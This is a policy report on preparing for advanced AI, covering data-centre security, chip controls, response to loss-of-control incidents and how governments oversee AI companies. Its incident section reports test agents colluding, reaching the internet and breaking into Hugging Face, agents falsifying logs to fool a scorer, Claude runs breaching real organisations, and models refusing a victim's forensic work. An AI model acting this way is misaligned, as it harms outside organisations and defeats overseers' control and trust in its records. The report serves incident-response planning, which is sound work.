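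Only governments can realistically protect data centres from missiles. They can also warn companies about threats they discover through secret intelligence. But air defences are scarce, and a battery used to protect a data centre is unavailable to protect an air base. Taxpayers can fairly ask a company that receives this protection to meet a minimum security level in return.

**Dispersal** spreads the work over many smaller sites, as Mazarr recommends, but it has practical problems.

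### How many sites a training run needs

Suppose a training run needs 946 megawatts, as much power as the whole of Colossus 2, and each site can devote 80% of its power to the run. The number of sites needed is 946 divided by 80% of each site's power in megawatts, rounded up.

| Size of each site | Sites needed | Share of the run lost with one site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 MW | 1 | 100% |
| 300 MW | 4 | 25% |
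| 100 MW | 12 | About 8% |
| 20 MW | 60 | About 2% |

Twelve sites are much harder to destroy than one, but something is more likely to go wrong at at least one of them. If each site has an independent 10% chance of being out of action, a single large site is available 90% of the time, while all 12 smaller ones are available only 28% of the time. With three spare sites, at least 12 of the 15 would be working 94% of the time, but this requires 25% more capacity. A company could avoid buying spares if it had software that let a training run continue, a little more slowly, on the remaining 11 sites when one fails.

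Dispersal also makes theft more likely. If every site holds a copy of the weights and has a 2% chance of theft per year, the annual chance of at least one theft rises from 2% with one site to about 22% with 12. The SL5 standard's rule that each enclosure must fit in one building also favours using fewer sites. A company worried about both dangers could train its newest model at one or two heavily guarded sites and spread older, less sensitive models more widely.

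### Chip controls and smuggling

Governments can also try to keep advanced chips away from a rival. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In late 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which is powerful but not its best. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though fewer may have arrived.

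Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power in other countries, but a rule issued in mid-November 2026 restricts this. It requires a licence before a data centre anywhere uses American chips to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling.

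The policy as a whole is hard to explain. The chips approved for shipment to Chinese companies would fill about 1,200 data centres of 750 chips each, though the chips vary in power. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos. This exemption will be hard to police because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance rent chips for their shops and apps as well as for building advanced models.

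The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling another 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain because smugglers don't report their sales, but criminal cases suggest that the trade is large. In March, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. According to an indictment in another case, a company showed a visiting American officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which had gone to China.

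Only eight such officers worked abroad last year. The number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. Chips that report their own location would make the sticker trick much harder. Nvidia has built software for this but opposes making it compulsory. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would do so.

If the new rule ended all remote access and nothing replaced it, China would lose 24% of its AI computing power. Assuming its total doubles every year, this would set it back by log₂(1/0.76) years, or a little under five months. If smugglers moved half of the chips China had been using remotely into the country, the delay would be only about two months. Some people in the industry expect small operators that serve only Chinese customers to try smuggling their chips in.

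### Whether controls slow China or make it self-reliant

Mint reports an estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by roughly six months, and supporters of the controls think those months matter. The rented chips may now go to American companies. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money, which is good evidence that the controls were hurting the company at the time.

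Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure that pushed China to develop its own chips. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. A Chinese chipmaker with a worse product can find plenty of customers if the better one is illegal, and their money pays for the next design. Scarce chips also encourage researchers to find more efficient methods. But Beijing made self-reliance in chips a national goal in 2015, and Chinese factories still cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the most advanced ones. The controls probably sped up an effort that would have happened anyway.

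Both effects can be real, because the shortage is immediate and a new chip industry takes many years to build. A planner who expects AGI by 2028 should put most weight on the delay. One who expects it in the 2040s should worry more about China no longer needing American chips, since Washington would lose its leverage well before it mattered most. Either planner can track the share of China's AI computing power that comes from Chinese-made chips. If that share rises quickly while China's total computing power keeps growing, the controls are losing their effect.

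## Responding to AI agents that no one controls

Security at AI companies mostly aims to keep thieves and saboteurs out. In July 2026 the threat came from inside OpenAI, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in.

For a planner, loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. In misuse, a person wants the harm, as the gangs that ran ARTEX did. In an ordinary malfunction, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update, the software does not try to get around attempts to block it. Police can arrest a criminal and engineers can withdraw an update, but responders have to find an uncontrolled agent and take away the computers it runs on. These cases can overlap, since a criminal might release an agent he cannot recall,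 and arresting him would not stop it.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be "impossible". He argues that governments have to prepare for the second kind by investing in resilience that leaves such an AI with much less to attack.

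### What happened in 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

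Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done, and looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among them. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

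They went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, and copied four private code repositories. The harm to customers was small for such a deep intrusion. According to an account quoted by the security specialist Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to tests of this kind.

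| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal system, and switch it off |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who did it |
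| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI stops the test |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a version of the models that it had missed |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

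Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into three real organisations during 6 of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a harmful software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The rate was about one run in 23,500, but companies run so many tests that even at this rate some will harm real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, so it went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks.

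Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue. The company therefore describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its makers intend. That seems fair for some of the runs but not all. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then convinced itself otherwise. The newest model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped of its own accord once it recognised that the target was real. This is encouraging, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

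None of this was a lasting loss of control. OpenAI could end its agents' work by stopping the test, because the models ran on its own computers. Anthropic says that Claude never copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. The OpenAI agents were working towards a better score. Their activity fell sharply on 12 July when many of the runs ended, for reasons the investigators do not know. An AI that no one could stop would need computing power beyond its owner's reach, and enough money or stolen access to keep it. But the incidents do show that hundreds of agents can organise an attack before their owner notices and can act to stop them.

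### Who knows, and who can act

A response has six steps, and for most of them the people with the information are not the people a government would normally put in charge.

| Step | Who has the information today | Who can act today |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The AI company sees its agents, and the victim sees the intrusion | Each of them, on its own systems |
| Attribute | The AI company, the victim and any outside services the agents used each have part of it | Police and intelligence agencies, if the companies share their records |
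| Cut off | Whoever owns the computers and accounts the agents use | The same owners, or a government with a court order or emergency power |
| Warn others | Whoever has worked out what happened | Companies can tell known victims, and national cyber agencies can tell everyone |
| Restore services | The victim | The victim |
| Investigate | Mainly the AI company | Mainly the AI company, unless a court or regulator steps in |

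Detection has to work at night and on weekends. If a company has security staff only from nine to five on weekdays, an attack that takes 13 hours and begins at a random time has a 38% chance of starting and finishing while nobody is on duty. The Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

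OpenAI now has AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work, and the company is building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. It says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though that is easier to claim in hindsight. The 30-minute rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common. With a million runs a day and one false alarm per 100,000 runs, staff would have ten false alarms to clear daily, and researchers whose work kept stopping would press for a higher alert threshold.

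### Why attribution comes first

A victim can lock an intruder out without knowing who it is, but the agents will go on attacking other targets until someone finds the computers they run on. Attribution also determines whether a government calls a company, sends the police or considers retaliating against another state. In a RAND exercise about a cyberattack by rogue agents, Predd and colleagues found that participants needed attribution to shape the international response.

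Schneier thinks the same attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The US government would have had to decide whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack, and the company's assurance that its agents had merely been cheating on a test would have sounded absurd.

Attacks by a state, a criminal and a stray agent often leave similar traces because all three can use the same model, public tools and stolen passwords. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company could tell an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model was involved or whether it was commercial or open-weight. Knowing the model would not have been enough to identify who was behind the attack, since outside groups can use a company's model, as the suspected Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 did with Anthropic's Claude.

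An intruder's apparent motive can help investigators work out who is responsible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals are behind 60% of intrusions that look like this one, states behind 30% and stray agents behind 10%. Investigators then find that the intruder took test data and ignored everything it could have sold. If stray agents behave like this half the time, states 5% of the time and criminals 2%, the chance that a stray agent was responsible rises from 10% to 65%. But a state that knew this could imitate the pattern. If 20% of state intrusions showed it, a state would be the most likely culprit at 49%, with a stray agent at 41%.

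The agents' motive is also hard to establish, even with their reasoning written down. OpenAI says its agents were looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". All three describe motives more innocent than espionage, but nobody outside OpenAI could have read the reasoning during the attack.

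OpenAI and Hugging Face settled the matter by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. An outside account that the agents had used also appeared in both companies' investigations. Neither company could have made the connection alone. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. If a government had asked that day whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, OpenAI could honestly have said that it knew of no link.

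Governments should therefore be able to ask every frontier developer to search its logs for particular accounts and addresses, and should treat an early answer that nothing was found with caution. Such a search could quickly identify a stray agent from a large company, the case in which retaliating against a state would be the worst mistake. It would not identify an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computers.

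### Cutting the agents off and warning others

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July but took until 23 July to report that everything using the same family of models had shut down. Six days later, it found one more version running. A company can avoid some of this delay by keeping a current list of where each model runs and who can switch it off.

Revoking credentials matters as much as cutting off computing power, because another agent can use the same passwords to continue where the last one stopped. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also needed to keep copies of the affected systems, since deleting everything at once would have destroyed the evidence.

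Stopping agents on rented servers would be slower. The cloud company can disconnect a customer but may not know what the customer is running. If the model is open-weight, no developer can switch it off everywhere, so responders would have to approach each host separately, perhaps in several countries.

The first warning should go to organisations the agents may have entered, even if the facts are incomplete. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims on Monday. The two it reached had not detected anything and had spent the weekend unaware that someone else held their passwords. A wider warning can list the accounts to block and the passwords to change without explaining how the agents got in.

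Warning other countries is harder, and the United States and China have not agreed how serious an incident must be before they use their new channel. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that international bodies write their own protocols, which they could activate in a crisis without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could prepare a protocol for other incidents.

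### Restoring services and finding out why

OpenAI's experience is a good argument for restarting slowly. It found the compromised internal system on 5 July, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests two days later. Agents reached the internet within another day. On 19 July, agents using a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Whoever approves a restart should not be the person waiting for the test results, and the search for anything agents left behind should cover every system they could write to.

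Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced passwords, including some it had no evidence were stolen. A hospital or water company would need much longer to do this. Jackson thinks damaging incidents involving AI agents may become persistent, in which case operators would need a permanent budget for recovery.

Investigators also need AI. Hugging Face used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that usually takes days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and it advises other organisations to have such a model checked and ready. A defence ministry might not want to depend on a Chinese model, so it would have to find an alternative before an emergency or arrange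 for trusted responders to use commercial models with fewer restrictions.

Investigators cannot assume that the agents' own records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified some entries. The changes they saw were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but larger ones might have been harder to spot. Companies should store at least one copy of the records where agents cannot reach it.

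The outside inquiry was useful but limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 full transcripts but could not question the main model. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include OpenAI's own response or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting choices.

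METR wants future inquiries to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and to judge whether the developer's remedy will work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Aviation accident investigators similarly publish an early factual report and a later one on causes.

Hugging Face reported the breach to the police before it knew that another company's software was responsible. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law, and compares the case with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and led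 to its author's conviction. Prosecution might make companies more careful, but it would also give them a reason to stay silent when their logs match a victim's.

### Extreme measures

All six steps assume that someone can find the computers involved and turn them off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three measures that a government could in principle take quickly and on its own against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

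A nuclear explosion high above the Earth creates an **electromagnetic pulse** that can damage electronics over a huge area. An American test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. An explosion at that test's height of 400 km is in line of sight of about 15 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface. Covering all the world's land would take at least ten explosions, and in practice many more because the areas overlap and the pulse varies in strength. The pulses would knock out power, water and hospitals, while a well-shielded data centre might survive. Other nuclear powers could easily take the explosions for the start of a war.

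**Shutting down the internet.** The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so no single switch can turn it off. Governments have cut off their own countries, but a global shutdown would need the operators of most of those networks to act together. It would stop payments and many emergency services, and would cut off the people trying to coordinate the response. Copies of the AI would keep running on machines that still had power. If a shutdown removed 99% of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 doubled every day once the network came back, the number would be back to 10,000 in under a week.

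Sending a specialised AI to defeat a rogue one could in theory do far less damage than the other two measures. But it would have to enter computers without their owners' consent, and an AI capable of defeating a powerful rogue AI could itself be dangerous if its makers lost control of it. No one has shown that such a system would work.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the RAND paper, reports that none of the three is reliable and that all risk catastrophic collateral damage. Officials would also have to decide without knowing how dangerous the AI was. If they saw a 50% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance that a shutdown would prevent it, the shutdown would be justified only if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as the shutdown. A pulse that killed large numbers of people would almost never meet that standard.

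Vermeer's work is more useful for showing how much depends on acting early. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Europe report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), includes prevention in its recommendations. It calls for governments to help protect model weights and methods, and for developers to build security in from the start. Security that stops thieves from copying out the weights also makes it harder for an agent to do so.

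Some governments have begun to plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering the possibility of catastrophe. In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already proposed borrowing methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. Listing AI incidents is only a start, because a plan also has to name an official who can call a data centre at any hour and have their instructions followed.

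### How remote the danger is

Many people think a rogue AI that survives on its own is too remote to plan for, and the 2026 incidents partly support this view. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The models also lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. In OpenAI's tests, running its models with the software and instructions used in its products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. A frontier model also needs scarce and expensive chips, so an escaped copy would have trouble finding somewhere to run unnoticed.

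But companies will keep testing their strongest models with safeguards off, because they have to find out what the models can do. The combination was also less rare than it sounds, since OpenAI's records show agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in May, two months before the attack. As open-weight models improve and need fewer chips for the same work, an escaped model will have more places to run undetected, and hosts will find it harder to distinguish from a model run by a paying customer.

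Neither side can reliably estimate the risk, but the case for the ordinary steps doesn't depend on an estimate. Overnight staffing, lists of where models run and the ability to search logs quickly would all help against criminals who use AI agents, so they have a good chance of passing the no-regret test. Preparing to use an electromagnetic pulse or a global shutdown would not pass it. A useful sign that much more spending is warranted would be an agent still running, on computers its owner cannot reach, a day after the owner tried to stop it.

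## Organising government, companies and allies

No government agency could have switched off the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. Governments have the authority to investigate crimes, negotiate with other states and use force, and a duty to protect people from attack. But a few companies own the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them best, so planners have to decide who gives the orders when a company and its government disagree.

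### Five ways to work with AI companies

Voluntary agreements are the quickest option. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Their executives also promised to meet regularly to set best practices, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that falls behind its competitors could quietly do less than it promised, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

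The government may also let the AI industry set up its own standards body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have one, FINRA. It works partly because the law requires most brokers to join and a government regulator can overrule it. A purely voluntary body for AI would lack both features.

Contracts give a government more control over a company because the government can refuse to pay. It can demand tests, security measures and access to records as conditions of a sale. But contracts only cover what the company sells to the government, and the company can choose not to sell.

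Regulation also binds companies that don't want to cooperate, and it protects careful ones from being undercut. But it is slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU adopted it three years later after adding rules for general-purpose models. Regulators also have to compete for experts with AI companies, which can pay far more.

Emergency powers are faster, but nobody knows how far the courts would let a president use them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies put defence orders first. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on large training runs, and Trump cancelled the executive order in 2025. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Even if the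 government lawfully ordered a company to hand over a model, the engineers who understand it could still quit.

The last option is a state-run project. In June 2026 the Republican congressman Pat Harrigan proposed that the Pentagon study whether to build its own AGI in a "centralized, highly secure" project (Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Such a project would have one chain of command, so an official could order it to stop. It would also be expensive, since a single $40 billion data centre would take up about 3.5% of the $1.15 trillion in the House's defence bill for 2027. The project would have to recruit many of its researchers from the companies, and it might convince China that the two countries were in an all-out race.

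A government can combine these methods. Contracts and voluntary agreements may be enough while the government and the companies want the same things. For when they don't, the government needs a law that at least requires companies to report serious accidents and specifies who can order them to stop.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When talks broke down in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to force its cooperation under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic replied that these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

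Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon applied the risk label, which barred its staff and contractors from using Anthropic's models, according to tportal's *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija*. Anthropic went to court, where the first rulings conflicted. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies for work on classified networks. Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose".

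Both the government and Anthropic had reasonable arguments. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a commander can't let a supplier veto a mission that has already begun. Anthropic knows how its models fail, and it could also argue that the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate how easily AI can combine legally available data about millions of people.

"Any lawful purpose" is a weaker limit than it sounds because the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, number 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In June a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the directive's reviews when there is an "urgent military need" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Congress must now be notified within 30 days of a waiver, but the weapon could already be in use by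 then.

The six-month phase-out roughly indicates how dependent the Pentagon had become on one supplier. Only a few of its seven new agreements could provide a replacement for a frontier model, as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon mainly supply chips and cloud computing. Under the June memorandum, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must also make it quicker to adopt models "from multiple vendors". ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

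Having more suppliers would not solve every problem, since several might object to the same use. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by agreeing limits before it signs a contract, and by requiring a notice period longer than the time it needs to switch suppliers. It could also stop penalising companies for caution, because a company that saw what happened to Anthropic might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model is not ready for combat. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories.

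### Who is in charge in Washington

Several American bodies now share the work, and most of their deadlines fall in 2027.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Pentagon forms the AI Futures Steering Committee |
| 1 June 2026 | Pentagon forms its model assessment team |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report |
| About 12 February 2027 | End of the Super Intelligence Force's first 120 days |
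| 1 June 2027 | Assessment team's framework for judging AI models |
| 31 December 2027 | Steering committee closes |
| 1 January 2028 | Pentagon finishes assessing its major AI systems |

The AI Futures Steering Committee is the body most directly concerned with AGI. *S. 2604*, Senator Mike Rounds's original bill (Rounds, 2025), called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress changed the name but kept AGI among the committee's duties when it put the committee into section 1535 of the defence act for 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must produce a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, assess how rivals might use AGI, and work out how commanders could override AI. Because the policy is defined relative to existing systems, its scope changes whenever a company releases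 a more advanced model.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon formed the committee on time. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by 30 June 2026, and there seems to have been no confirmation since. The law did not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's formation. In a March letter to Hegseth, Senator Jim Banks stressed the committee's importance and asked for a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

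The committee only has to meet once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due if it began on time, or perhaps twice if it began in October. It has no staff or budget of its own, so its busy members may leave the work to juniors. The report could still be useful because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which reproduces the law. Congress can use the committee's last 11 months to ask what has changed because of the report.

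Section 1533 set up the team that will decide how the Pentagon judges AI models. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, a campaign group that lobbied for the section, says it gives oversight "a durable institutional footing". But the section's timetable is very slow. If a new frontier model comes out every three months, about eight will appear between the law's passage in December 2025 and the deadline for the assessments. Hegseth wants each new model in use within 30 days, so the armed forces could adopt a model and replace it before anyone assesses it under the framework. The law lets the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments, which might save some time.

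The assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and leave out those still in research. A cyber unit of 50 people could therefore run a very powerful agent that falls outside the requirement. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will judge such systems.

The team's leader heads the Pentagon's Superintelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon renamed the office in November 2026 without changing its mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. The office runs GenAI.mil and Maven, an intelligence and targeting system. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Sections 1533 and 1535 still use the leader's old job title.

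Outside the Pentagon, the Super Intelligence Force coordinates AI policy across the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). At its first meeting on 15 October, it commissioned a study of AI's risks and set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the committee on incident reporting. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) leads the one on law enforcement, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure.

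The Super Intelligence Force has warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton says the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. Both can go to court when a law is broken, but neither has a frontier AI law to enforce.

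### What the 2027 defence bill would add

The House version of the next defence bill would create a programme to record and fix incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI that the Pentagon develops, buys or uses. The programme would not have covered OpenAI's test in July. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed.

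MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes another House provision, which is meant to speed up the approval and use of new models. The Senate version would allow a separate command for autonomous systems and direct the Pentagon to prepare to use AI agents throughout the department. It would also set out autonomous weapons policy in much more detail than the House version. The House version would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both bills partly as attempts by Congress to limit the Pentagon's power over policy.

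Harrigan's proposed amendment would do more for AGI planning than any of these provisions. Besides studying a state-run project, the Pentagon would define levels of AGI, run exercises, work with AI companies to plan its response to a crisis, and look for gaps in its legal powers. At least half of the technical staff assigned to this work would need a graduate education in AI or equivalent experience. That would help with the shortage of expertise if the Pentagon could recruit enough qualified people.

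### Reporting accidents and ordering a stop

| | Who tests for security risks | Who must report | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI, a federal testing centre, by agreement with companies | Developers covered by state laws | No official has a clear general power |
| Britain | AISI, by agreement with companies | No specific duty on AI developers | Ministers, possibly, under emergency law |
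| EU | Developers, with checks by the Commission's AI Office | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The Commission, for models on the EU market |
| China | Regulators check many public services; military tests are secret | Network operators, for serious cyber incidents | The internet regulator and other authorities |

California requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted under California's definition, most of which requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The deadline also runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report.

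Some in Congress want to override state AI laws, and Basumallik and colleagues think the defence bill could be used to try again. If Congress overrode them without creating a federal duty to report such accidents, American AI developers might not be legally required to do so. The voluntary system Michael's committee is designing would cover more events than California's law, including "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", but companies could choose not to report them.

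The penalty for hiding an accident may need to be several times the business a company would lose by reporting it. As a rough example, suppose news of an accident would cost a company $50 million in lost business, and a hidden accident has a 20% chance of coming out anyway. Before any penalty, staying silent costs $10 million on average, which is $40 million less than reporting. Since the company would be penalised only 20% of the time, the extra penalty for hiding the accident must exceed $200 million ($40 million divided by 0.2) to make reporting cheaper. California's largest fine is $1 million per violation. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

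Governments can also make it less risky for AI companies to report their mistakes. American pilots report many mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and does not punish them. The Pentagon is a poor choice to receive AI companies' reports, because it buys from these companies and has recently blacklisted one. A separate office could take the reports and pass urgent warnings to the Pentagon.

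Britain has some of the best government AI testers, but no law requires companies to submit their models for testing. In an emergency, ministers can make regulations that lapse after 30 days at most, and Parliament can reject them within a week. Nobody has tested whether ministers could use this power to stop an AI system, and it would not apply to data centres abroad.

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Under its code of practice, developers should submit a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict or withdraw a model. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop a test inside an American company. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for defence or national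 security, which remain the responsibility of individual countries.

Chinese regulators assess many public AI services before release and can suspend them. Network operators must generally report a serious cyber incident within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. These rules were not written mainly for runaway AI, and much of the pre-release testing concerns political content. China can probably stop a domestic service fastest, but outsiders can't tell how well it tests models for dangerous capabilities or whether companies feel safe reporting problems.

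### What allies share and what they withhold

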